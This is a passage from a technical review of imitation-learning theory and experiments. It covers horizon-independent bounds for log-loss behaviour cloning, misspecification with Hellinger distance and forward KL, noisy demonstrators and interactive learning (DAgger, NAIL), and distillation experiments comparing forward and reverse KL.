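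In the difficult task for stochastic demonstrators, a choice between two branches every K steps determines the reward for the next K steps. The demonstrator picks one branch slightly more often than the other. The n training trajectories contain nH/K such choices, too few to detect a bias much smaller than √(K/(nH)). As a result, with probability at least 1/8, the learner loses reward of order √(HK/n), which equals √(σ²/n).

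The learner has to match how often the demonstrator takes each branch. Always choosing the more common branch would not solve the problem, because the reward is unknown to the learner and the less common branch may be the better one.

If each trajectory has only one important choice, K = H and the reward gap is on the order of H/√n, so the number of trajectories needed to keep the gap below a fixed amount grows as H². Suppose each step can earn up to 1, H is 500, and log|Π| and δ are as before. Guaranteeing a reward gap of at most 1 then takes about 98,000 trajectories for a deterministic demonstrator and, using the total variation bound, 12.3 million for a stochastic one. Doubling H doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

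The dependence on σ² is hard to avoid even outside these worst-case constructions. For text generation, Foster and colleagues prove that, for every demonstrator and every reward, once n is large enough there is an alternative demonstrator so similar to the first that any method must incur a loss of order √(σ²/n) on at least one of the two, if the reward might also have the opposite sign.

### What "horizon-independent" requires

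Bounds without an explicit H can still grow with the length of the task if the total reward or the size of the policy class does. The table shows the order of the guaranteed reward gap, omitting δ and smaller terms. L is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, and L₁ is the logarithm of the number of rules available at a single step.

| Demonstrator and policy class | Total reward at most R | Reward of up to 1 per step |
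|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | R × L / n | H × L / n |
| Deterministic, separate parameters for each step | R × H × L₁ / n | H² × L₁ / n |
| Stochastic, shared parameters | R × √(L / n) | H × √(L / n) |

A fixed R is natural for tasks with a single outcome, such as solving a problem or reaching a destination, but less so if every step can cause separate harm.

With parameter sharing, the same network chooses the action at every step, as in a language model. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 10 actions. There are 10^1,000 deterministic policies that ignore the step number, so log|Π| is about 2,300, and a million trajectories guarantee an h² of at most 0.0046. If the policy can follow a separate rule at each of 500 steps, log|Π| rises to about 1.15 million and the bound rises to 2.3, which is useless because squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2.

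The proof uses realizability to show that the chosen policy fits the recordings at least as well as the demonstrator's policy. If the policy class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy, that step fails, and the guarantee for log-loss training can depend on the horizon.

Policy classes in practice are usually infinite, since their parameters can vary continuously. Foster and colleagues therefore replace |Π| with the number of representative policies needed to approximate every policy in the class. To approximate whole trajectories to precision ε, they approximate each step to precision ε/H. For policies with a fixed number of parameters, the bound then depends only logarithmically on the horizon, but for more flexible classes the dependence can be much stronger. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) uses a bound of this type for actions rounded to a finite set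 of values.

Rounding addresses a weakness in the guarantee. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the guarantee is uninformative for deterministic demonstrators with continuous actions. If a demonstrator always steers at exactly 1 and an imitator at exactly 1.001, their distributions do not overlap, so the squared Hellinger distance is 2, the same as for a much larger steering error. For physical control, a bound that accounts for the distance between actions would be more informative.

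### What asking the demonstrator can still add

The quadratic bound was a major reason for developing interactive methods. Ross and Bagnell proposed two in their 2010 paper, both of which slowly hand control from the demonstrator to the learner. They report improvements in two video games, *Super Tux Kart* and *Mario Bros.*

DAgger, which came a year later, queries the demonstrator in the situations the imitator reaches. Its guarantee depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. Let μ be the most that a single wrong action can reduce the expected total reward if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a deterministic demonstrator in the class, the reward gap is of the order of

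μ × H × log|Π| / n

If one wrong turn reduces a driver's reward by at most one unit, μ is 1 and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, but μ can be as large as R when mistakes are irreversible.

This was a clear improvement on the quadratic bound, but log-loss behaviour cloning has a bound of order R log|Π|/n, which is just as good when μ is 1 and the reward at each step can be as high as 1. Foster and colleagues conclude that interaction cannot improve the worst case without further assumptions about the policy class. They argue that earlier experiments that favoured interactive methods do not contradict this, because they typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function, and interaction may help for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

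They identify several such reasons. If each step has its own parameters, a log-loss version of DAgger has a bound of order μ log|Π|/n, ignoring a term logarithmic in H. With R = 500 and μ = 1, this bound is up to 500 times better than behaviour cloning's. But most practical systems share parameters across steps, so they would not get this improvement.

Interaction can also let a learner avoid a difficult imitation problem. In one two-step task, the first step offers N actions, and the demonstrator chooses at random from half of them. Any other action leads to a situation the demonstrator never reaches, where one of two actions fully corrects the mistake. Behaviour cloning has to learn which half the demonstrator uses, and if it must return a policy from its class, it needs a number of recordings proportional to N. An interactive learner can act at random, reach the unfamiliar situation about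 half the time, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Seven episodes are enough for a 99% chance of learning the correction, after which the reward gap is zero.

Yet in half of its trajectories, this learner starts with an action that the demonstrator would never take. Its total variation distance from the demonstrator is at least 0.5, and its squared Hellinger distance is at least 0.59. The zero reward gap is reassuring only if the reward includes everything that matters. Someone who wants a system to behave like a person would not consider this learner a success.

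A demonstrator can also tell the learner how much worse each alternative action would be. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced a method that uses this information. Foster and colleagues construct a variant of the two-step task in which many actions correct a mistake and the demonstrator chooses among them at random. An interactive learner that receives the extra information needs to find only one action that is no worse than the demonstrator's, so a few episodes are enough. Recordings annotated with the same information do not help, because they never show the situation where the correction is necessary. Interaction without it does not help much either, since the learner then has to work out which actions the demonstrator uses.

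The last example contains a situation that the demonstrator never enters, but where the demonstrator's answer would reveal which of two policies they follow. A learner that deliberately explores this situation can identify the demonstrator's policy in a few episodes, but DAgger never reaches it because neither candidate policy does. All these tasks are artificial, but they show that interaction can be valuable even when the horizon is only two steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes a separate case for training on the learner's own trajectories when the expert's feedback is noisy.

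### Experiments with longer and shorter tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions on four tasks, using neural networks as demonstrators. For each horizon, they recorded n trajectories, trained a newly initialised network with the same architecture on log loss, and compared its average reward with the demonstrator's. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average was at most 1 at every horizon. With this scaling, the theory predicts that the reward gap will not grow with the horizon unless the policy class has to become more complex.

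| Task | What the demonstrator does | Reward gap as the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Makes a simulated two-legged figure walk | Roughly constant |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari game from screen images | Constant or slightly smaller |
| Car | Steers around obstacles on a grid | Slightly larger |
| Dyck | Completes a string of brackets | Larger |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, with the same demonstrator throughout. Longer runs required more walking or play but no new skills. The results fit the theory well. Foster and colleagues suggest that performance in BeamRider may improve with the horizon because longer trajectories contain more examples of the same behaviour.

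The Walker2d experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Its demonstrator always took the mean of a normal distribution, while the imitator learned a normal distribution with some spread, so the imitator could come close to the demonstrator but not copy it exactly. The experiment therefore suggests that the result holds somewhat more widely than the theorem guarantees.

The results on the language task are less clear. A small transformer learned to close three types of bracket in the correct order, and another learned to imitate it. Each starting string needed exactly H more symbols to complete it, and the reward was 1 for a valid completion and 0 otherwise. With the number of recordings fixed, the reward gap grew with H, although the paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of the horizon.

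Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task's difficulty, since closing a longer string requires a more complex policy. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the logarithm of the product of the norms of the demonstrator's weight matrices. It grew considerably with H in the bracket task and only mildly in Car, which matches the pattern of the reward gaps. This explanation is plausible, but weight norms are an indirect measure, and it makes the theory harder to refute because a growing gap can be attributed to greater complexity instead of counting against the theory. Bracket strings are also much simpler than ordinary text. The claim that long answers need not accumulate errors therefore rests mainly on the theorem.

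The experiments do not show a clear advantage for log loss over squared error. The two performed similarly in Walker2d and Car. In BeamRider, imitators trained with squared error did not improve even with 500 trajectories, but the researchers suspect numerical problems or poorly chosen settings.

They did find evidence that Hellinger distance is a useful measure. During a Walker2d training run with 500 trajectories of 500 steps, lower estimated Hellinger distance went with higher reward. Log loss on held-out recordings was about as informative. When they trained on squared error instead, some versions of the imitator had almost the same squared error but very different rewards, while Hellinger distance still predicted reward well.

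### The size of a large network's policy class

The worked example used log|Π| = 20, but nobody can look up this number for a large network. Counting every possible setting of the parameters gives a value too large to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. With a million trajectories, the bound on squared Hellinger distance would be about 22,000. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2.2 trillion trajectories.

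This count overstates the difficulty, because many settings produce nearly the same behaviour and training reaches some more easily than others. Large networks often generalise well from far fewer examples than the count would require. Foster and colleagues describe neural network generalisation as an active area of research, and leave open which complexity measure determines how much data imitation needs for an arbitrary policy class.

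A partial remedy is to give different policies different shares of the failure probability δ in the union bound. If the shares are fixed before anyone sees the recordings, log(1/w) replaces log|Π|, where w is the share given to the policy that training selects. If log(1/w) were 20, about 29 bits would be enough to specify the trained imitator in a code fixed in advance. So few bits seem unlikely to specify a large language model trained from scratch, though they might specify a choice among a few candidate models that existed before the recordings were made.

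Measuring the distance directly would avoid the problem, but it requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which recordings of a person don't include. For a large network that imitates people, the theorem therefore shows how the error should shrink as data grows, but not how large the error is for any particular system.

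## When the model cannot match the demonstrator, or the demonstrator errs

The horizon-free guarantee for log-loss training assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's exact policy and that the recordings show the behaviour the learner should copy. Both assumptions often fail in practice, because a small model cannot reproduce everything a person writes and people make mistakes that nobody wants copied. Whether errors then grow with the length of the task depends on the divergence and on whether the learner sees only recordings or can ask the demonstrator about the learner's own trajectories.

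### How log loss can select the worse model

In a misspecified problem no imitator reaches zero, so Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained imitator with the best member of its class:

h² of the trained imitator ≤ C × (smallest h² in the class) + a term that shrinks with more data

Here C is the approximation factor. For log loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon H. Their example can be pictured as a support agent who always sends a fixed 500-token reply to each kind of request. One request in 10,000 concerns a rare fault, and 11.5% concern billing. The policy class contains two models:

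- Model A makes errors only on the rare fault, where it gives each correct token a probability of 10%.
- Model B makes errors only on billing, where one reply in five starts with a wrong token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an error | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.0243 |
| Forward KL | 0.115 | 0.0257 |

With enough data, minimizing log loss selects Model B, which produces 230 times as many faulty replies as Model A. Model A incurs a log loss of 500 × log 10, or 1,151, on each rare request, while Model B incurs only log(1/0.8), or 0.22, on each billing request.

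The length of the reply causes the problem. If replies had only five tokens, Model A would have almost the same squared Hellinger distance but a hundredth of the log loss, and minimizing log loss would select it. More data does not help, because Model B has the lower true forward KL.

The example depends on a model class in which fixing one fault reintroduces the other. A network with spare capacity would learn both kinds of reply.

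### An upper bound for log loss

The factor can be infinite if models in the class may give the demonstrator's actions arbitrarily small probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than W times the probability that any policy in the class gives it. In the example, W is 10. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator that log loss selects then satisfies

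h² ≲ [ log(|Π|/δ) + log W × log(1/δ) ] / n + (H log W / δ) × (smallest h² in the class)

The factor H log W comes from bounding forward KL in terms of squared Hellinger distance, h². If the ratio is at most W at each step, it is at most W^H over a trajectory, so every policy's forward KL is at most (2 + H log W) times its h². With unlimited data, log loss selects the policy with the lowest forward KL, which is no greater than the forward KL of the policy with the smallest h². Since h² never exceeds forward KL, the selected policy's h² is at most (2 + H log W) times the smallest in the class. In the example, this limit is 1,153, and the selected policy's h² is actually about 120 times the smallest.

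The division by δ comes from unlucky samples. If the best model fails badly on a very rare kind of trajectory, a single such trajectory in the data can outweigh all the others. Rohatgi and colleagues remove this factor by training on several separate parts of the data and then choosing among the resulting models with a more robust method.

If the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities are available, mixing a small share of its probability into the imitator's before taking the logarithm also removes the condition on W. No recorded action can then produce a very large loss, and the factor is of order H log(Hn)/δ.

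### Why other step-by-step losses have the same problem

Replacing log loss with another loss that sums over steps does not remove the growth with H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for policy classes with separate parameters at each step. Their result covers any learner that fixes its rule for each step before seeing how the demonstrator acts later. Even if the learner knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to the current step, on some tasks its expected h² is of order H times the smallest h² in the class.

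Under squared Hellinger distance, the imitator's best choice at one step depends on which later steps it can match, because an early error adds nothing to the distance on trajectories that the imitator will later get completely wrong. This is not true of forward KL, which sums the per-step divergences with weights that depend only on the demonstrator.

A significant weakness of the proof is that the smallest h² in the class it constructs is 2^(−H), which is about one in a million for 20 steps and 10^(−151) for 500. Multiplying a number that small by 500 has no practical effect. Rohatgi and colleagues leave a stronger construction as an open question.

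### Avoiding the factor, at a price

The ρ-estimator, a method that the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed, achieves a constant approximation factor. It compares every policy in the class with every rival. Let r be the probability that the policy gives to a recorded trajectory, divided by the probability that the rival gives to it. The recording then contributes

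(1 − √r) / (1 + √r)

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method adds up these values over the recordings and selects the policy whose worst total against any rival is lowest.

In the support example, a request about the rare fault counts almost exactly 1 against Model A, instead of 1,151. Each billing request counts 0.056 in Model A's favour, and billing requests are over a thousand times as common. Model A's average against Model B is −0.0063, so the ρ-estimator selects Model A.

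For any demonstrator, the selected policy's h² is at most a constant times the smallest h² in the class, plus a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n. The first constant is 68 in the proof by Rohatgi and colleagues. Since h² never exceeds 2, this guarantee is informative only if some policy in the class has an h² below about 0.03.

The method is impractical for training a large network, because the learner must search over pairs of policies and cannot split the comparison into separate steps. It is still practical for choosing among a few trained models, since the computation grows only with the square of their number.

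A faster algorithm for training may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple language model that computes token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. Training it on log loss is easy. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the approximation factor below every power of H, even with only two possible tokens. The assumption is that it is hard to learn which bits of a string are being summed from examples labeled odd or even, when some of the labels are wrong.

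This result does not rule out a factor such as √H and does not apply when the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities. For models with two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns blocks of K steps together and reduces the factor to order H/K. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply as K grows.

### In forward KL, the approximation factor does not grow

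Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study the same problem but measure everything in forward KL. They also assume a limit on the ratio of probabilities, and write G for its logarithm, so G = log W. If all steps share one rule from a set Π₀, then for any ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss training gives

forward KL ≲ (1 + ε) × (smallest forward KL in the class) + ((1 + ε)²/ε) × (HG + 1) × log(|Π₀|/δ) / n

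If each step has its own rule, the logarithm becomes log(H|Π₀|/δ). The approximation factor no longer contains H, but the data term does. The earlier example used a million trajectories, log|Π₀| = 20 and δ = 0.01. With those values and H = 500, W = 10 and ε = 1, the data term is about 0.11 before the hidden constant, whereas the bound on squared Hellinger distance in a realizable problem was 0.000049. Reducing ε to 0.1 triples the data term.

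The difference comes from the chain rule, which makes the one-step values of forward KL add up exactly to its value for the trajectory. For squared Hellinger distance, the one-step values can sum to anywhere from h²/7 to H × h², where h² is the value for the trajectory and H is the horizon. Suppose an imitator acts completely wrongly at every step in 1% of trajectories, and which trajectories these are is determined at the start. Its h² is 0.02 for any horizon, but the one-step distances add up to 0.02 × H. A method that controls the steps separately cannot distinguish this imitator from one whose errors are spread over many different trajectories.

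Xu and colleagues prove that the growth of the data term is unavoidable. For some classes, every learner that returns a member of the class has an expected forward KL of at least order H × G² × log|Π| / n for some demonstrator in the class. They extend this conclusion to shared parameters by letting the demonstrator fall outside the shared class, but that step is loose because some of the error then belongs to the approximation term. However, forward KL can be at least H/(4n) in the one-parameter class of Chen and colleagues, so sharing parameters does not remove the growth.

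A learner also cannot guarantee an approximation factor of exactly 1 with a data term that shrinks as 1/n. In some misspecified problems, every learner has at least a constant probability of exceeding the smallest forward KL by order H/√n, because random variation in the demonstrations can hide the difference between two models that are almost equally wrong.

### Is the growth an artefact?

Xu and colleagues call the growth in squared Hellinger distance a "metric-induced artifact". They argue that forward KL gives the better description because training minimises it, and because more data can reduce an estimation error but not an approximation factor.

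In the support example, log loss selects Model B whether we evaluate it in forward KL or squared Hellinger distance. Model B has the lowest forward KL in the class, so its approximation factor in forward KL is exactly 1, but in squared Hellinger distance it is about 120 times worse than Model A. Under either metric, it sends a faulty reply 2.3% of the time.

The factor of H is now contained in the value the guarantee starts from, the lowest forward KL in the class. That value is 0.0257, almost 130 times the lowest squared Hellinger distance, and Model A's forward KL is 575 times its squared Hellinger distance. Xu and colleagues note that the smallest divergence in a class usually grows with the horizon. With unlimited data, log loss selects the policy with the lowest forward KL, so a factor of 1 in forward KL is true by definition.

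| | Squared Hellinger distance | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation factor of log loss | Up to order H log W | Near 1 |
| Data term with shared parameters | Order log\|Π\| / n | Order H log\|Π\| / n |
| Best value in the support example | 0.0002 (Model A) | 0.0257 (Model B) |
| Value of the selected model | 0.0243 | 0.0257 |
| What a user learns | The class may contain a much better imitator that log loss misses | Log loss finds nearly the lowest forward KL, which may itself be large |

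The extra errors in the example are real, and the word "artifact" is therefore misleading for anyone who cares how often the imitator does something a human would not. Squared Hellinger distance limits that probability directly. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn forward KL into a bound on the reward gap, but the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 2. If the best model in the class has a forward KL from the demonstrator of 0.01 per token, the total over 500 tokens is already 5.

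Model B can still be the right choice. Model A almost never gives the human's reply to the rare fault, and if that reply is an emergency instruction, omitting it may be worse than sending many faulty billing messages. Forward KL penalises this omission far more heavily than squared Hellinger distance does, but a single omission can then outweigh every other difference between the model and the human. If every model in the class has infinite forward KL, even a guarantee with an approximation factor of 1 gives no useful bound.

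Changing to reverse KL does not solve the problem either, because Liu and colleagues prove an approximation factor of order B for it, and B can grow with the horizon.

### Letting the model grow

Both analyses fix the policy class in advance, whereas Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, let it grow. They train a recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time, and then slightly larger ones, until the extra size lowers the log loss per token by less than ε²/(4k), where k is a chosen number of tokens.

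A small network reads a human-written opening and the next k tokens, which come from either the human or the final model, and raises an alarm on some of these texts. For any such network, the alarm rate differs between the two sources by at most ε, on average over positions in the text. If the difference were larger for some network, a slightly larger model could contain that network and use it to lower the probability of text that raises the alarm. This would have reduced the log loss by more than the stopping threshold.

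The required model size depends on k, ε and the size of the test, but not on document length. This is encouraging about misspecification, since it suggests that making a model large enough can remove any fault that a small test can detect. But the guarantee covers only k tokens at a time, each time as a continuation of human text. If a model made a detectable error in 10% of ten-token windows, it would pass with ε = 0.1, yet 99.5% of its 500-token answers could contain an error. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size, and its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially in k.

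### Demonstrators who slip

A learner can also have a suitable policy class but poor recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* describes a demonstrator whose intended policy is π* but who slips with probability η at each step. A slip replaces the intended action with one drawn from a noise distribution ν:

observed policy = (1 − η) π* + η ν

The goal is to match the clean policy π*, which belongs to the policy class. In the simplest version, the learner knows both η and ν.

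Given only recordings, the learner can add the same noise to each candidate policy and choose the one whose noisy version has the lowest log loss. The usual theorem then guarantees that the noisy imitator is close to the noisy demonstrator. It does not follow that the clean versions are close. For a deterministic demonstrator and a class of deterministic policies, the bound becomes

h² between clean imitator and clean demonstrator ≲ (1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

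Suppose two candidate policies differ only at the last step of a run without slips. The chance that a recording reaches this point is (1 − η)^(H−1), which shrinks exponentially with H. With 500 steps and a 1% chance of slipping at each, about one run in 150 contains no slip. At 5%, it is about one in 140 billion. The researchers prove that in the worst case, any method that uses only recordings needs a number of them that grows exponentially with H.

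This worst case requires mistakes that hide what the demonstrator would have done next. A driver who drifts slightly and then corrects course still shows a learner how to drive, so mistakes in ordinary recordings may do much less harm.

### Asking about the imitator's own trajectories

Interaction avoids the exponential growth. As in DAgger, the learner asks the noisy demonstrator what they would do in each situation the learner reaches, but does not carry out the answer. A demonstrator's mistake then makes one answer wrong without affecting the rest of the trajectory.

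When the demonstrator and the candidate policies are deterministic, the clean h² is at most of order 1/(1 − η)² times the noisy h², which is measured between the noisy demonstrator's answers and those of a noisy copy of the imitator, both collected along the imitator's trajectories. This bound does not depend on the horizon H. For general policies, the bound is of order √H / (1 − η) times the square root of the noisy h².

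Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL in either direction, so the smaller of the two KLs can replace it in both bounds. The direction affects only how answers are compared. Either way, they are compared in situations the imitator reaches, whereas trajectory-level forward KL uses situations the demonstrator reaches. Training with reverse KL still requires the demonstrator's probabilities, so it is better suited to a demonstrator that is a model than to one that is a person.

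The paper turns this into an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every policy. In each round, a weighted mixture of the policies acts and receives noisy answers, and policies that predict the answers well gain weight. At the end, the algorithm returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. Its expected h² is of order

(H / (1 − η)) × √( log|Π| / n )

The number of trajectories needed therefore grows only with H². The table compares this with the bound for recordings, assuming general policies, H = 500, log|Π| = 20 and a target of 0.1. It omits constants and δ, so only large differences are meaningful.

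| Chance of a slip per step | Recordings needed | Own trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 510 million |
| 2% | 2.5 billion | 520 million |
| 5% | 6 × 10^15 | 550 million |

By these bounds, recordings are better than the interactive method when slips are rare compared with 1/H, even though the interactive method's bound grows only polynomially. Recordings are much worse when slips are far more common than 1/H. The bound for NAIL may also be loose, since the corresponding lower bound grows only in proportion to H.

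### Slips or habits?

In practice, the learner does not know η and ν, and without them it may be unable to distinguish a demonstrator's mistakes from her intended behavior. Suppose recordings show an assistant asking for help 30% of the time. She may intend to ask that often, or she may intend always to answer directly and ask by mistake 30% of the time. The learner cannot tell which is true, however much data it has.

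*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the clean demonstrator is deterministic. It also assumes that η is at most α, that a slip leads to any particular action with probability at most ρ, and that α(1 + ρ) is below 1. Under these assumptions, the intended action is always the most common one. A modified version of NAIL then achieves an expected h² of order

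log|Π| / ( (1 − α(1 + ρ))² × n )

without knowing the noise. With slips of up to 20% spread evenly over 50,000 tokens and the same target of 0.1, this is about 310 trajectories before constants, whatever their length.

These assumptions are reasonable when each step of a calculation has one correct result and the slips are typing errors, but they are dangerous when a person varies their actions on purpose. A learner that treats everything except the most common action as noise will turn the assistant into Imitator 2, which never asks for help.

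### Experiments with noisy teachers

The paper's experiments compare five ways of training a student on a teacher. One is behaviour cloning on recordings of the noisy teacher. The other four train on the student's own trajectories, with either forward or reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples these trajectories. In the variants based on NAIL, the student always takes its most probable token. The NAIL variants use ordinary gradient descent instead of keeping a weight for every policy.

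In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. After its first wrong total, it answered at random until the end. About 0.3% of its recordings contained no errors.

| Training method | Clean teacher | Noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on recordings | Learned fastest | Failed |
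| Sampled trajectories, forward KL | Stayed near chance | Failed |
| Sampled trajectories, reverse KL | Learned more slowly | Failed |
| Most-probable-token trajectories, forward KL | Perfect accuracy | Perfect accuracy |
| Most-probable-token trajectories, reverse KL | Perfect accuracy, but slower | Perfect accuracy |

Training on the student's own trajectories was not enough, since both methods that did so failed with the noisy teacher, whichever direction of KL they used. This is partly due to the task's design. Once the student's text contained a wrong total, the teacher answered at random, even in the version without added noise. Sampling from the student made wrong totals more likely, so the student received few useful answers. A teacher that could recover from a student's error would probably narrow the gap.

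The researchers also trained on mixtures of the two KLs. All mixtures eventually reached perfect accuracy, but those with more weight on forward KL learned fastest from the clean teacher. With the noisy teacher, intermediate and mostly reverse mixtures reached perfect accuracy about 100,000 trajectories sooner than pure forward or pure reverse KL. Under forward KL, the student sees the correct token in the teacher's sampled answer, whereas under reverse KL it gets feedback only on tokens it has tried.

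The second task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 (the student) learned from a 1-billion-parameter version (the teacher). Before training, the student solved 9.09% of the problems. The teacher solved 59.89% at temperature 1, the clean setting, and none at temperature 4, which makes token choices far more random.

With the clean teacher, all four methods that used the student's trajectories clearly beat behaviour cloning. Both forward KL versions reached about 40%, and the reverse KL versions ended slightly lower. The advantage of interaction, which the noise theorems do not explain here, may come from misspecification, since the student is much smaller than its teacher.

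With the noisy teacher, behaviour cloning and both sampling methods ended at 0%, below the untrained student. The main text describes only the reverse KL version with most-probable-token trajectories as effective. According to the appendix, the forward KL version also rose above 9.09%. The results for mixtures of the two stayed close together, which supports the appendix.

Temperature also differs from the noise in the theorems. It flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps their order, so the best token remains the most probable one. A student with access to those probabilities, as in the reverse KL version, can still recover the teacher's ranking of tokens even when the teacher's sampled answers are useless.

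## Experiments that change the divergence

Bounds describe what training could achieve, but the result of a real training run also depends on the network, the optimiser and the data. Experiments can keep these fixed and change only the divergence. The first experiments used small games and simulated robots. Recent ones mostly train a small language model to copy a larger one. The larger model's probabilities are available, so researchers can calculate KL exactly in either direction at every token.

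### Small games and simulated robots

Ke and colleagues matched well-known imitation algorithms to divergences: behaviour cloning to forward KL, DAgger to total variation, and GAIL, which trains against a discriminator, to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS). JS is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to an equal mixture of the two. Like squared Hellinger distance, it is symmetric and always finite.

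Their simplest test has three actions. The expert takes *a* or *b* with equal probability and never takes *c*. The learner can always take *a*, always take *b*, or follow a mixed policy that sometimes takes each of the three. Minimizing reverse KL led to one of the single-action policies, while minimizing forward KL or JS led to the mixed policy.

A policy that always takes *a* has infinite forward KL, so minimising forward KL selects the mixed policy even if it takes *c* 98% of the time. Minimising JS, total variation or squared Hellinger distance selects the mixed policy only if it takes *c* less than half the time. These three divergences are symmetric, so they penalise dropping half of the expert's behaviour as much as acting unlike the expert half the time.

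On a small grid with an undesirable square in the centre, minimising reverse KL again led to one of the expert's routes, while minimising either of the other two divergences led to an unsafe compromise. These tests mainly confirm the arithmetic, because none of the available policies matched the expert exactly.

Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with JS on six simulated robot tasks. Policies trained with reverse KL earned more reward on three tasks and about the same on the other three. However, the experts had only one way of moving. Training also stalled until the researchers mixed in some of the true reward, so this was not pure imitation.

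Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why methods like GAIL beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce. These methods might do better because they do not use forward KL, or because they compare the states the imitator reaches with those the expert reaches. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built FAIRL, which makes the same comparison as the existing method AIRL but uses forward KL instead of reverse KL.

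AIRL and FAIRL differ only in the reward they give the imitator. Let ℓ be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the imitator's for a state-action pair. AIRL's reward is ℓ, and FAIRL's is −ℓe^ℓ. If the imitator takes an action in some state 22,000 times as often as the expert, ℓ is about −10. AIRL then gives a reward of about −10, while FAIRL gives about 0.0005 and so barely discourages the behaviour.

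The table shows the average rewards after training on four demonstrations, when each policy takes its most likely action.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (forward KL) | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL kept the whole advantage, so the direction of KL cannot explain it. The researchers attribute the advantage to matching which states are visited. When the policies sampled their actions, FAIRL beat AIRL in all twelve combinations of task and number of demonstrations, although they say either method can outperform the other with enough tuning.

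That conclusion is slightly too narrow. AIRL and FAIRL also trained through interaction with the simulator, while behaviour cloning used only recordings, subsampled to one step in twenty. Foster and colleagues later found that behaviour cloning's reward gap in Walker2d stayed roughly constant for episodes of up to 500 steps, which suggests that cloning need not drift away from the expert's behaviour. Neither of the 2019 studies compared forward and reverse KL on a demanding task with several good ways of acting, where the choice between them should matter most.

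### Why a student trained on forward KL is more varied than its teacher

In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Nicolas Zucchet and Scott Linderman prove an exact relation for a language model at a minimum of forward KL. On average over contexts,

entropy of the student = entropy of the teacher + KL(teacher||student)

The student is therefore more varied than its teacher by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove.

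The proof considers what happens when the student becomes slightly more or less certain. A language model calculates a score z(x), called a logit, for each token x and gives the token the probability q(x) = e^(z(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let p be the teacher's distribution. If every logit is multiplied by t, the log loss in one context is

L(t) = −t Σ p(x) z(x) + log Σ e^(t z(x))

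Its derivative at t = 1 is

Σ q(x) z(x) − Σ p(x) z(x)

The last layer of the network can rescale all logits together, so this derivative must average to zero over contexts at a minimum of the loss. The average logit is then the same under the teacher and the student. Because log q(x) is z(x) − log Z, the average of −log q(x) is also the same under both. This average is the student's entropy when taken under the student and the log loss when taken under the teacher, so the student's entropy equals the log loss, which is the teacher's entropy plus forward KL.

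Suppose a human assistant gets easy and hard questions equally often, and her imitator cannot tell them apart. She answers directly 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and otherwise asks for help. Minimising forward KL gives an imitator that answers directly 70% of the time. Its entropy is 0.611, which equals the human's average entropy of 0.509 plus the average forward KL of 0.102. This equality holds only on average across questions. On hard questions alone, the imitator's entropy is lower than the human's, which is 0.693.

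Reverse KL has no such relation and can raise or lower entropy. In this example it also makes the imitator more varied than the human, though less so than forward KL does. Now suppose the human answers directly half the time on both kinds of question, and otherwise asks a colleague about the easy ones and consults a manual for the hard ones. An imitator that minimises reverse KL always answers directly, because any other action would sometimes be one she never takes on that kind of question.

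| Human's behaviour | Human's average entropy | Imitator trained on forward KL | Imitator trained on reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two actions, different frequencies | 0.509 | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| One shared action, one that differs | 0.693 | 1.040 | 0 |

In Zucchet and Linderman's toy language model with 64 tokens, reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy, but raised it when the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher spread its probability too widely. They derive that when the teacher is nearly uniform and the student has h dimensions for n > h contexts, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by a fraction 1 − h/n of the gap between the teacher's entropy and the maximum. This fraction is the same for forward and reverse KL, and is 94% with 128 dimensions and 2,048 contexts.

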